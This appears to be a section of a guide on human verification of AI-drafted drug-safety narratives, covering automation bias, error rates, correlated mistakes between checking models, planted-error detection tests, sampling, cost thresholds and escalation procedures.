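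Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 65% of cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The explanations were also about three times as long as the plain output, so they take longer to read.

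Other kinds of explanation have failed to protect people from AI errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians benefited much less from a language model when its answers were biased, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore the benefit.

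Citations matter especially for regulatory documents, since reviewers expect a source for every claim, but a source can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the claim. In the skin disease experiment, physicians rated whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the AI.

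Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations. A physician who found the AI's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, even though the instructions were to judge the two separately. The result is still a good reason not to accept a linked source as evidence that anyone has checked it. If a narrative cites the dosing record for one dose, that link does not show the dose increase nine days before the injury.

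Showing physicians how confident to be in AI recommendations had encouraging results in one trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Three models from different families produced the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

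The trial tested the aids together, so the gain could have come from either the traffic light or the benchmark figure. The company would have to run three extra models on every draft and deal with the false alarms. Those models may catch errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself, because models can share the same blind spots. If all four overlook a dose increase, the physician sees a green light beside a narrative that omits it.

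A more specific warning would point to the missing fact. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags possible omissions and invented statements in medical summaries. In a preliminary study with three clinicians, the flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, but there were about 25 flags per review. A reviewer who treated the flags as a complete list would miss the rest of the omissions. None of these experiments tested a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" by itself, though it is probably the easiest warning to provide and the one people see most.

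The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically, yet the faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done. Giving the same course to the company's 40 writers and physicians would take 800 staff hours, and it would be risky to check AI output less because staff had been trained.

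Making people accountable for their decisions might encourage them to look more carefully. Dratsch recommended it to RSNA, the radiologists' society, as a way to reduce automation bias, but none of the experiments here measured its effect. Accountability may also limit how much time AI saves. In a small pilot, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They reported no significant time savings because they remained responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. Accountability can also increase deliberate deference if a company asks people to explain only their disagreements with the AI. It would be fairer to ask for the evidence behind some of their agreements too.

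### Why a better model's errors can be harder to catch

People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were fine. With a more accurate model, physicians would see longer runs of good drafts. The obvious mistakes may also disappear first, leaving the plausible but wrong sentences and subtle omissions that readers are least likely to question.

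Suppose an attentive physician labels 1,000 side-effect reports as serious or not serious and is right 90% of the time. A model labels the same reports and is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 260 reports. The physician will be right on 180 of these and the model on 80, so when they disagree she should usually trust her own label.

If the model is instead right 98% of the time, it and the physician disagree on only 116 reports, and the model is correct on 98 of them. If she has nothing else to go on, her best policy is to accept the model's label every time. She will then make fewer mistakes than she would alone, but she will catch none of the model's 20 errors. This helps explain why adding a person to an AI that is more accurate than they are often fails to improve on the AI alone. To do better than the model, she needs to reread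 the 116 reports on which they disagree, which is much less work than rereading all 1,000. That would still not reveal the two reports that she and the model both got wrong.

The finished work may still improve, however. The number of errors that reach the regulator depends on both how many are in the drafts and the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that a check finds. The figures below are invented and cover 2,000 narratives.

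| Model | Drafts with a missing fact | Detection rate | Narratives still incomplete after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| New model with half the errors; writers skim | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| New model with a fifth of the errors; writers skim | 40 | 10% | 36 |

The finished narratives are slightly worse in the second row despite the better model, but much better in the third, where the writers are just as careless. Once a model leaves facts out of fewer than 80 drafts, the finished set will have fewer incomplete narratives than before, even if the writers catch none of the omissions. But this comparison counts every omission equally. If the 36 incomplete narratives all lack a dose increase before a liver injury, they could mislead the regulator more than 80 scattered omissions would.

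Large trials in medical imaging suggest that radiologists can be vulnerable to automation bias and still find more cancers with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading. An interim analysis found the same false-positive rate in both groups, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse with AI. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI-supported group.

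*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a fairly accurate model rarely caused this kind of harm. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The AI in the skin disease experiment was less accurate, but physicians still corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing its output and abandoned only 23 right ones.

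These results justify using AI for those tasks, but they don't justify assuming that better models make checking unnecessary in general. The Swedish researchers could count cancers that the screening missed because some appeared later, but a fact missing from a narrative may never come to light unless someone goes back to the patient's records.

### How far the findings apply to drug development

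No published experiment appears to have measured how many AI errors medical writers, drug safety staff or regulatory reviewers catch. The nearest evidence is *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), which describes what experts found when they looked for faults in AI-drafted text for regulatory documents. They found no critical regulatory errors, but the AI had claimed dose-response relationships where none existed and had written 11 hours where the correct figure was 7. It had also left out dose regimens, control group results and other information, and the experts judged the omissions serious enough to make the documents unsuitable for submission. The study gives no detection rate because nobody knew how many errors the text contained.

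Drug safety staff have written about the need for checks on AI, but the experiments to measure how well those checks work are missing. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, specialists at the FDA consider AI useful for sorting reports and coding narratives, but want human oversight and quality assurance before the output informs regulatory decisions.

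Errors in narrative work should be easier to catch in some ways than those in the clinical experiments. A writer can check a date or dose against the trial database, whereas a radiologist has no record of the correct reading of a mammogram. Human review can also be very effective under some conditions. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors may be easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

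Other features of the work should make errors harder to catch. A physician in an experiment might judge six or 20 cases, while a medical writer may have to check hundreds of similar narratives before a deadline. The writer may also know the data less well than she would have a few years ago. Joshua Kim made this point to medical writers at a 2026 conference, according to AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*. Writing a study report from scratch takes a long time, but by the end the writer knows which results mattered and where the protocol was ambiguous. Someone who receives a finished draft has to check it without that knowledge.

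The experiments also used unusually high error rates, because researchers need enough errors to measure. Wrong advice made up 30% of the later mammography suggestions in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and half the recommendations in both trials by the group in Pakistan. If the company's model omits an important fact from 2% of drafts, its writers will see far fewer errors than those physicians did. The writers may catch a smaller share of those errors, even though fewer reach the regulator in total.

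Most of the models are also weaker than those now available. GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which the skin disease experiment used, are all well behind the leading models of December 2026, so their natural error rates are a poor guide to those of a current tool. The findings about planted errors should stay relevant longer because they concern how people respond to wrong advice, but a newer model may present its wrong advice more convincingly.

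People may behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare real consultations with specialists. The researchers checked whether physicians had adopted the chatbot's content and found no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot and those who did not. This suggests that physicians were not copying it wholesale, but it is weaker evidence that they caught its errors, because a physician can write a note in her own style and still leave out an important fact that the chatbot omitted.

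The general finding probably applies to drug development, because researchers have observed it in several kinds of medical work and with both human and machine advice. The percentages do not transfer, however, because the miss rate can vary with the type of error. If a company used Biro's two-thirds to estimate the share of faulty narratives its writers would miss, the estimate could be far too high for wrong dates, which writers can look up, and too low for missing dose changes.

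## Checking AI outputs and how much checking is enough

Miss rates vary so much between kinds of work that the invented company has to find out how effective its own checks are. Verification means checking an AI output against sources or evidence independent of the AI. Rereading a draft can reveal a garbled sentence or a contradiction, but it does not count as verification.

### What each kind of check finds

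| Check | What it involves | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Finding the source of each statement in the draft | Invented and misread facts | Facts the draft leaves out |
| Recalculation | Working out each figure again from the data | Wrong intervals, totals and percentages | Correct sums done on wrong data |
| Reconciliation | Comparing dates, doses and results with the trial database | Mismatches, and omissions if the comparison starts from the database | Errors in the database |
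| Blind second person | Doing the same work from the records without seeing the draft | Misreadings and omissions | Errors in records or instructions that both people used |
| Second AI | Having another model compare the draft with the records | Many inventions and slips, at low cost | Errors that both models tend to make |
| Independent checklist | Listing the facts a narrative needs before opening the draft | Omissions | Anything nobody thought to list |

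Tracing an AI's claims to their sources misses omissions, and it can also miss errors when the cited passage is genuine. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four language models extract details from 67 registry records of brain stimulation trials. One trial included deep brain stimulation, which requires surgically implanted electrodes. All four models labelled the trial non-invasive, and each cited the sentence that named the implant. A checker who only confirmed that the quotation was genuine would have passed all four answers.

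Ordinary software is usually the best tool for recalculation. For the liver injury narrative, a program can subtract 3 March from 12 March and compare the result with the "nine days" in the text. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) uses fixed programs to check whether the numbers agree in the tables, figures and listings of trial reports, while a language model can help match labels that differ in wording. In a test with varied labels, adding the model raised recall, the share of relevant items found, from 0.588 to 0.993.

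A program can reconcile a draft with the database in two directions. It can check each date and dose in the draft against the database to find wrong values. It can also list every dose change the database records in the month before the event and report any that the draft doesn't mention. The second check would catch the missing dose increase in the liver injury narrative, and repeating it for all 2,000 narratives would take almost no extra work.

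A mismatch between the draft and the database needs attention, but the error may be in the database. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation oncology notes, manual review found that about 7.5% of the routinely entered test data did not match the reviewed values.

A second person who works without seeing the AI draft can find almost any kind of error, but writing a whole narrative again takes another two hours. The company could reduce this time by asking that person to extract only a few facts, such as the dose history and the other medicines. Using a checklist takes even less time. The checklist should cover what a physician needs to judge causation, including dose changes, other medicines, relevant laboratory results and what happened after the participant stopped the drug. The company should build it from the rules for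 study reports and its physicians' knowledge of the drug, because a checklist based on AI drafts would probably omit the same information the drafts omit.

### Why some checks repeat the error

Several checks against the same source can all miss an error in that source. Suppose an export from the trial database accidentally omits one hospital's dosing records. A model drafts patient narratives from the export, a second model compares the drafts with it, and a writer traces every statement back to it. Both checks will pass a narrative that leaves out a dose increase, and so would a third check against the same export. Comparing the narrative with the original database would reveal the omission.

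Using one AI model to check another can miss errors that both models make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers itself.

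Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, tested whether human review can safely be skipped when models agree. Four leading models of early 2026 extracted 22 facts from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four agreed on 910 items, but 43 of these answers (4.7%) were wrong, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wording. Each model was wrong about 18% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about two of the 1,994 items analysed, and they would rarely have given the same wrong answer. Some of the extra shared errors may come from items that are hard for human readers too.

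Agreement also predicted a match with the experts' wording much better for simple facts than for complex ones. Unanimous answers matched for 96.6% of simple items but 38.1% of the most complex, although the most complex group had only 21 unanimous answers.

Checking an AI's output with a different kind of AI may not catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI for scoring text. The language models repeated nearly all of the other AI's confident errors, even at high effort.

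A second AI can still reduce some errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, describes a pair of older models that reached 94% accuracy on the items where they agreed and cut invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The drop in invented values makes sense if two models seldom invent the same one. But they may easily omit the same fact, because they have learned similar patterns for what belongs in a summary. The company would get more from a second model if it came from another supplier, worked from the original records, and listed the important facts before seeing the draft.

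### How many errors AI documents contain

*Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, a small study by Cossio and Pazos, is the closest to the running example. They used Google's Gemini to draft narratives from 30 published reports of side effects of semaglutide. The drafts scored 7.5 out of 10 on average. Their lowest score, 6.4, was for how clearly they stated the participant's treatment group and dosing dates, which a physician needs to connect an injury to a dose. These scores don't show how many narratives contained a material error, meaning one that could change a reader's judgement of what happened or whether the drug caused it.

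The format of the source probably matters. Those narratives came from free text, whereas *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (2026) describes a model that summarised a trial table with every cell labelled by type, and every number in the summary was correct. That was only one table, but it suggests that the company's tool, which also starts from structured data, may make fewer mistakes with numbers than in selecting what to include.

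In the AI drafts tested in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, a study by the drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave, omissions were a larger problem than errors. The drafts, which summarized laboratory and animal studies, scored above 89% for correctness, but the toxicology sections scored only 32% for completeness in one application and 59% in the other. About 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of study design, and every summary that required an analysis of the dose formulation omitted it.

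Before the study, the researchers had given that omission as an example of a critical regulatory error, but they reported no critical errors. A company that wants a meaningful error rate should therefore write down which errors count as material and have someone outside the project apply the definition. The study used a 2024 model, so its error rates are probably too high for a current one.

A high average score can also hide serious faults. In *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues assessed 180 sentences that their own company's tool had generated about 38 clinical studies. The sentences earned 87.4% of the available points, but 7.2% contained a critical inaccuracy and 8.9% had a critical omission. Subgroup results and subtle safety findings were among the most common problem areas.

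Results for data extraction vary widely. The models that Young and colleagues tested were right 93.7% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the item. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Literature Reviews in HTA*, 86% of 319 data points were good enough not to need extracting again. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found that an AI tool extracted 72.9% of items correctly, got 13.4% wrong, missed 7.9% and left 5.3% incomplete. It got about a quarter of cost figures wrong but only 9% of patient characteristics, which it more often missed.

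AI models may also fill gaps in the source with false answers. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2% of extracted items were completely false, and that false answers were more common when the source paper did not report the item. If a participant's record has a blank field for other medicines, a model might therefore state that the participant took none.

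Error rates look much smaller per sentence than per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences from AI-drafted clinical notes, in which 1.47% were invented and 3.45% involved omissions. If inventions were scattered at random, a 20-sentence document would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of affected documents would be lower. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a separate review of 356 notes, which found inventions in 11.5%, omissions in 18% and a potentially serious error in 5.3%.

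People make extraction errors too. Sanlier and colleagues cite research that found at least one extraction error in 85.1% of 201 systematic reviews of side effects. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists a comparison of 12,814 extractions from 107 trials, in which accuracy was 96.2% for a model alone, 95.3% for people alone, and 97.9% for people assisted by the model. In *Validation of an AI-Assisted Evidence Synthesis in HEOR*, AI extraction was 95.5% accurate and human extraction was 92.1% accurate.

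However, people working with AI can be more accurate and still miss more. *AI Time and Motion* compared ways of choosing relevant papers from 234 publications. People working with AI were more accurate than people alone (97.0% against 90.1%) but found fewer of the relevant papers (80.6% against 88.7%). The company should therefore count omissions separately from false statements.

### How many errors remain

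None of these studies provides a material error rate for the company's narratives. The rates below are assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic.

If 3% of the 2,000 narratives contain a material error, 60 are faulty. The residual error is the number of errors that remain after checking, which equals the original number multiplied by the share the check misses.

| Checking | Faulty narratives found | Faulty narratives left |
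|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| One check with a 40% detection rate | 24 | 36 |
| One check with a 70% detection rate | 42 | 18 |
| A 70% check, then one that finds half of what it missed | 51 | 9 |
| A 70% check, then one that misses the same errors | 42 | 18 |

A second check with a 50% detection rate cuts the 18 remaining errors to 9 only if the two checks miss errors independently. Suppose 42 of the original 60 errors are wrong dates and 18 are missing dose changes. A writer compares the dates with the database and corrects all 42. A colleague then makes the same comparison, which would have caught 30 of the 60 errors on its own. If those 30 are all wrong dates, she finds nothing new, and the 18 narratives with missing dose changes remain uncorrected. A colleague who starts from the dosing records might find fewer errors working alone but many more of those 18.

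### Planting errors to measure detection

A company cannot calculate its detection rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know how many errors its checkers have missed. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* proposes that companies disclose how much AI output people reviewed, who reviewed it and how often they disagreed with it. These figures would be useful, but a low rate of disagreement could mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewers missed most of the errors.

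The company can separate these possibilities by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many its writers find. If they find 35 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%, so if there were 60 real errors, the company could expect about 11 to 26 to remain. Finding 140 of 200 would give the same estimate but narrow the interval to about 63% to 76%.

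The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the writers find 24 of 25 planted date errors but only 11 of 25 planted omissions, or 70% overall. At that rate, they would miss 18 of 60 real errors. But if 50 of the 60 are omissions and the other 10 are wrong dates, they will miss about 28. The company should therefore plant enough errors of each important kind to calculate separate rates.

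The same test can show whether two checks are independent. If the first check misses 15 planted errors, the company can run the second check on those 15 drafts. If the second check finds half of all errors and is independent of the first, it should find seven or eight of them. If it finds only two, it adds much less to the first check than its overall detection rate suggests.

The exercise also tests the complete system, as EMA and the FDA recommend, if the writers work on the planted drafts among other narratives and under their usual deadlines. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes studies in which researchers inserted errors into radiology reports to see whether AI could find them, and cautions that such tests are not evidence of fewer errors in live reporting. Similarly, writers may find more errors in a special exercise than in their normal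 work.

A planted error must never reach the regulator. Someone outside the writing team should put the errors into copies, give each copy its own document number, and keep a restricted list of every change. The document system should block these copies from the submission folder. For each participant whose draft was copied, a different writer checks the clean draft, and only that version can enter the study report. If a writer finds a real error in a planted copy, the coordinator tells the person checking the clean draft.

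After the test, the coordinator withdraws and counts the copies. If even one of the 50 is missing, the company holds the submission. A program should also search the final report for the planted values and confirm that no narrative came from a test copy. The company should approve and file the test plan beforehand, so that an inspector who later finds a false dose in the archive can see why it is there. Writers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which drafts contain the errors.

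### What a sample can establish

Checking a random sample can show roughly how many errors the whole set contains. Suppose the company compares 300 randomly chosen narratives with the patients' records and finds no material errors. If 1% of all narratives had material errors, a sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5% of the time. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, or 20 narratives in 2,000.

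That calculation assumes the checkers would have noticed every error. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises to about 1.4%, or 28 narratives, and if they notice only 40%, it rises to about 2.5%, or 50 narratives. The same clean sample is much less reassuring if the checkers only read the drafts.

A smaller sample can be enough to show that there is a problem. If 3% of the narratives are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain at least one faulty narrative about 95% of the time. With a 70% detection rate, the checkers will notice at least one about 88% of the time, so they would still wrongly pass the whole set in roughly one project in eight. The company should decide before sampling what it will do if an error turns up. An error in the sample suggests that there are more in the rest of the set, so correcting that one narrative and filing the others would not be enough.

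Rare omissions are especially hard to measure with small samples. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, researchers used a language model to find why patients stopped taking a drug. To see what it had missed, they reviewed documents in which the model had found no reason, 100 for diabetes drugs and 100 for statins. None contained both a reason and the correct drug, so they could not estimate the miss rate. Under a looser definition, they found one missed reason for diabetes drugs and two for statins. From these they estimated that the model had found 91% of the reasons for diabetes drugs and 82% for statins, but the confidence intervals were wide, at 65% to 100% and 57% to 97%.

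The company can find more errors with the same effort by concentrating its checks where errors are likely. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, a model got 98 of 1,873 items from randomised trials wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned participant numbers. If the narrative tool tends to omit dose changes, the company could check the narrative for every participant whose dose changed shortly before the event, and a random sample of the other narratives. It should report the two error rates separately, because the first group is not typical of the whole set.

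Sampling suits the narratives because there are many of them, one tool drafts them all in the same way, and a fault in the tool will usually affect several. It works poorly for a single item that matters far more than the others. If one narrative describes the only liver failure in the trial, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including it, so the company should check that narrative directly.

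Checking a sample of AI outputs works poorly for the analysis that determines whether the drug was effective. A trial has only one such analysis, so reviewers can't estimate an error rate from similar results. Checking a tenth of the program code would not help much, since one wrong line about which patients to include could change the whole result. A second statistician should write a separate program from the trial protocol and the original data, without seeing the first program, and compare the results. Both statisticians also need to question the protocol, because two programs that follow it correctly will agree even if it defines the question badly.

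### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when:

**error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of the check**

The loss avoided by catching an error is the harm it would cause if left uncorrected, minus the cost of correcting it now. If a narrative has a 3% chance of containing an error and the check detects 70% of errors, the check has a 2.1% chance of finding an error in any one narrative. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the loss avoided is more than about 48 times the cost of the check.

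Suppose a writer spends 15 minutes listing the important facts from a participant's records before opening the draft, and her time costs $100 an hour. Each check then costs $25. Checking all 2,000 narratives would cost the company $50,000 and find 42 errors, or about $1,190 per error, so the checks are worthwhile if a missed error would cause a larger loss than that.

The threshold is higher for a second check because fewer errors are left to find. After the first check, 18 of 2,000 narratives (0.9%) are still faulty. If the second check finds half of those, it is worthwhile only when the loss from a missed error exceeds about 222 times the cost of the check. A better model also raises the threshold. If only 0.3% of drafts had a material error, the loss would have to exceed about 476 times the cost for even the first check to be worthwhile.

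The formula is much harder to use when the loss is harm to patients. No one has agreed on a price for a liver injury that a prescriber could have prevented if the regulator had noticed a pattern sooner. Patients bear most of this loss, so a company that counts only its own costs, such as delays and rewriting, will check too little.

The company can still use the formula to find the break-even point, then ask whether anyone would defend valuing the harm below that amount. Few people would argue that a missed sign of liver damage from a drug for millions of patients matters less than $1,190, so the company can conclude that the 15-minute check is worthwhile without agreeing on an exact value. A lighter check is easier to defend for a participant who broke a wrist in a car crash. Close cases need a physician's judgement, and the company should record the reason for each decision.

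The formula also doesn't override legal duties, such as the quality unit's duty to approve procedures, or replace the FDA draft guidance's grading by model risk. It is most useful for choosing among checks that provide enough oversight for that risk. For example, the program that compares dose changes with the drafts may find most of what a blind second writer would, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

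### When checking costs more than writing by hand

AI saves time only if drafting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand to the same standard. Viji Queen and colleagues report that their tool cut the human effort of drafting by 95.7%, but the reduction was only 47.8% once they included reviewers' time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took an average of 36 minutes to extract data from a paper. The AI took 27 seconds, and a person then needed 13 minutes to review the result.

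Reviewing an AI draft may not save time when the document is short. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomised pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025, in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Compared with physicians who wrote from scratch, those who reviewed AI drafts took longer on the referrals and finished each summary about a minute sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

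Large time savings may also mean that people are not checking enough. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries in which AI cut the median completion time from 23 minutes to 10. The researchers examined 11 of the summaries for safety, and nine contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

Writing a narrative by hand takes the company two hours. If a writer spends 15 minutes listing the important facts and another 30 tracing the statements in the draft, the AI saves up to 75 minutes, minus the time for corrections. If a second person writes the narrative without seeing the AI draft and the company spends 20 minutes comparing the versions, the process takes 140 minutes, 20 more than writing the narrative without AI.

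A comparison of AI drafts with handwritten notes has to check both for omissions, because people also leave things out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written a total of 36 notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of them left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the omitted items were not very important, which may be right, but it also shows that handwritten notes are an imperfect standard.

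If adequate checking still takes more work than writing those narratives carefully by hand, the company should write them itself or give the AI a smaller task that is easy to verify. For instance, the model could produce only a timeline of dates and doses, which a program can compare with the database, and the writer could select the other facts.

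## Escalating doubtful outputs and setting them aside

A writer who finds an error in a draft can usually correct it from the records. If she only suspects an error, she needs to be able to escalate the AI output or set it aside, and Inoue wants organisations to preserve the practical ability to do so. Whether she can do either shortly before a deadline depends mostly on what the company arranged beforehand.

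### The reviewer's options

For the 2,000 narratives, the company could divide the authority like this.

| Choice | When it fits | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The required checks found nothing wrong | Writer for the draft, physician for the final text |
| Correct | The records settle the right answer | Writer |
| Ask for more evidence | Records are missing or contradict each other | Writer or physician, who can hold the narrative while the hospital replies |
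| Escalate | The reviewer lacks the knowledge or authority to settle the doubt | Any reviewer, without a manager's permission |
| Set aside this output | The draft is unreliable throughout, or repairing it would take longer than starting again | Writer or physician |
| Suspend the tool | The same fault may affect other drafts | The owner named in the register, who must decide the same day if a reviewer asks |

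Correcting an output often takes more skill than seeing that it is wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier catalogue of ten designs for human involvement includes none in which the person abandons the task instead of correcting the output. A writer may see that the order of events in a draft makes no medical sense but not know the true order. If she can only accept or edit the draft, she may reword the sentence and leave the mistake in place.

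Setting aside one draft doesn't correct the same error in others. If a draft gives a dose in grams instead of milligrams, the writer can fix it in seconds, but the tool may have misread the units for every participant at that hospital. The writer should correct the draft and also tell the tool's owner, who can stop the tool until someone has checked it.

### What must be ready beforehand

Chiodo and colleagues cite earlier research that gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Their own list of reasons oversight fails includes too little time to react, fatigue and lack of courage. A company can reduce how much courage a reviewer needs.

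The company can start by setting aside a physician's time for escalated cases. If writers escalate 100 narratives, 5% of the total, and she spends half an hour on each, she will need 50 hours. If her schedule has no room for them, the cases will pile up and writers will stop sending them. She also needs the unedited draft and the same records the writer used. The company should name her and a deputy as the contacts, because people who share a mailbox can each assume that someone else will answer.

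The company also needs a way to finish without the AI. Suppose the owner suspends the tool with 500 narratives left. If each takes two hours to write by hand, ten writers would need two and a half weeks. If the submission has a fixed deadline in one week, the owner will find it very hard to suspend the tool, regardless of the procedure.

People who disagree with an AI may also need protection from the reactions of others. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* describes a randomised online experiment about lung scans. When a radiologist was less concerned than the AI, 47.9% of participants chose the radiologist's recommendation, compared with 63% when no AI was involved. There was no such drop when the radiologist was more concerned than the AI (64.5%). In a drug company, the pressure may instead fall on the person who wants to add a worrying fact. Reviewers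 who expect trouble for disagreeing may deliberately defer to the AI, so managers should not count escalations against anyone or use the number of overrides to rate staff.

### What should trigger an escalation

The company should specify some cases that reviewers must escalate even if they feel sure, because a reviewer who has missed an error won't doubt the output. The most familiar trigger is low confidence from the model. Another is an input unlike the data used to test the tool. For example, the company may learn little from the comparison of 300 drafts about how the tool handles a participant who switched from tablets to an infusion halfway through the trial. A program can find such participants in the database before the model drafts anything.

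The writer should also escalate a draft that conflicts with other evidence if they can't resolve the conflict. For example, the draft and the trial database may both list a participant as recovered, while a later hospital letter describes continuing symptoms. Cases with severe consequences, such as deaths and liver failures, should go to a senior physician regardless of the model's confidence.

The last trigger is a doubt that the reviewer can't explain. A physician may find a narrative odd before she can say why, and she should be able to escalate it with a note as short as "the timing looks strange". If the company demands a full justification, signing the narrative will be easier than escalating it. The company can check afterwards whether such doubts are worth pursuing. If ten of 50 narratives escalated this way contain a material error, compared with only 3% of all narratives, the escalations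 are a good use of time.

### How a threshold sends cases to people

A company can set a threshold for the model's confidence, so that outputs scoring below it go to a person and the rest go through. In an example with invented figures, a model labels 1,000 side-effect reports as serious or not serious. Physicians have labelled the same reports, so the company knows which of the model's labels are wrong.

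| Model's confidence | Reports | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or higher | 700 | 10 |
| 80% to just under 95% | 200 | 15 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 25 |

With a threshold of 80%, a physician reads 100 reports, which contain 25 of the 50 errors. With a threshold of 95%, she reads 300 reports, which contain 40 of the errors. If she corrects 80% of the errors she sees, 30 wrong labels remain under the lower threshold and 18 under the higher one.

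Under either threshold, the physician never sees the ten errors in the top group, so being more careful would not help her catch them. One of them might be a report that a patient "spent two nights on the ward", which the model labels not serious with 98% confidence because the word "hospital" never appears. The company can find such errors only in other ways, such as checking a random sample of the confident labels or sending her every report with certain features.

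The right threshold depends on costs. If a reading costs $10 and corrects 80% of errors, and a wrong label causes a loss of $500, a reading is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5%. The physician should therefore read the middle group, where 7.5% of labels are wrong, but not the top group, where 1.4% are. If a wrong label could delay the discovery of a fatal side effect, the loss would be far greater, and she should probably read all the groups.

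The company should also allow for chance in its test results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that measures the error rate among the answers a threshold would accept, calculates an upper limit for the true rate, and accepts as many answers as it can while keeping that limit below a target. In the example, 10 errors in 700 is 1.4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.4%. A company that tolerates at most 2% would have to raise the threshold or test more reports. The limit applies to new reports only if they resemble those tested.

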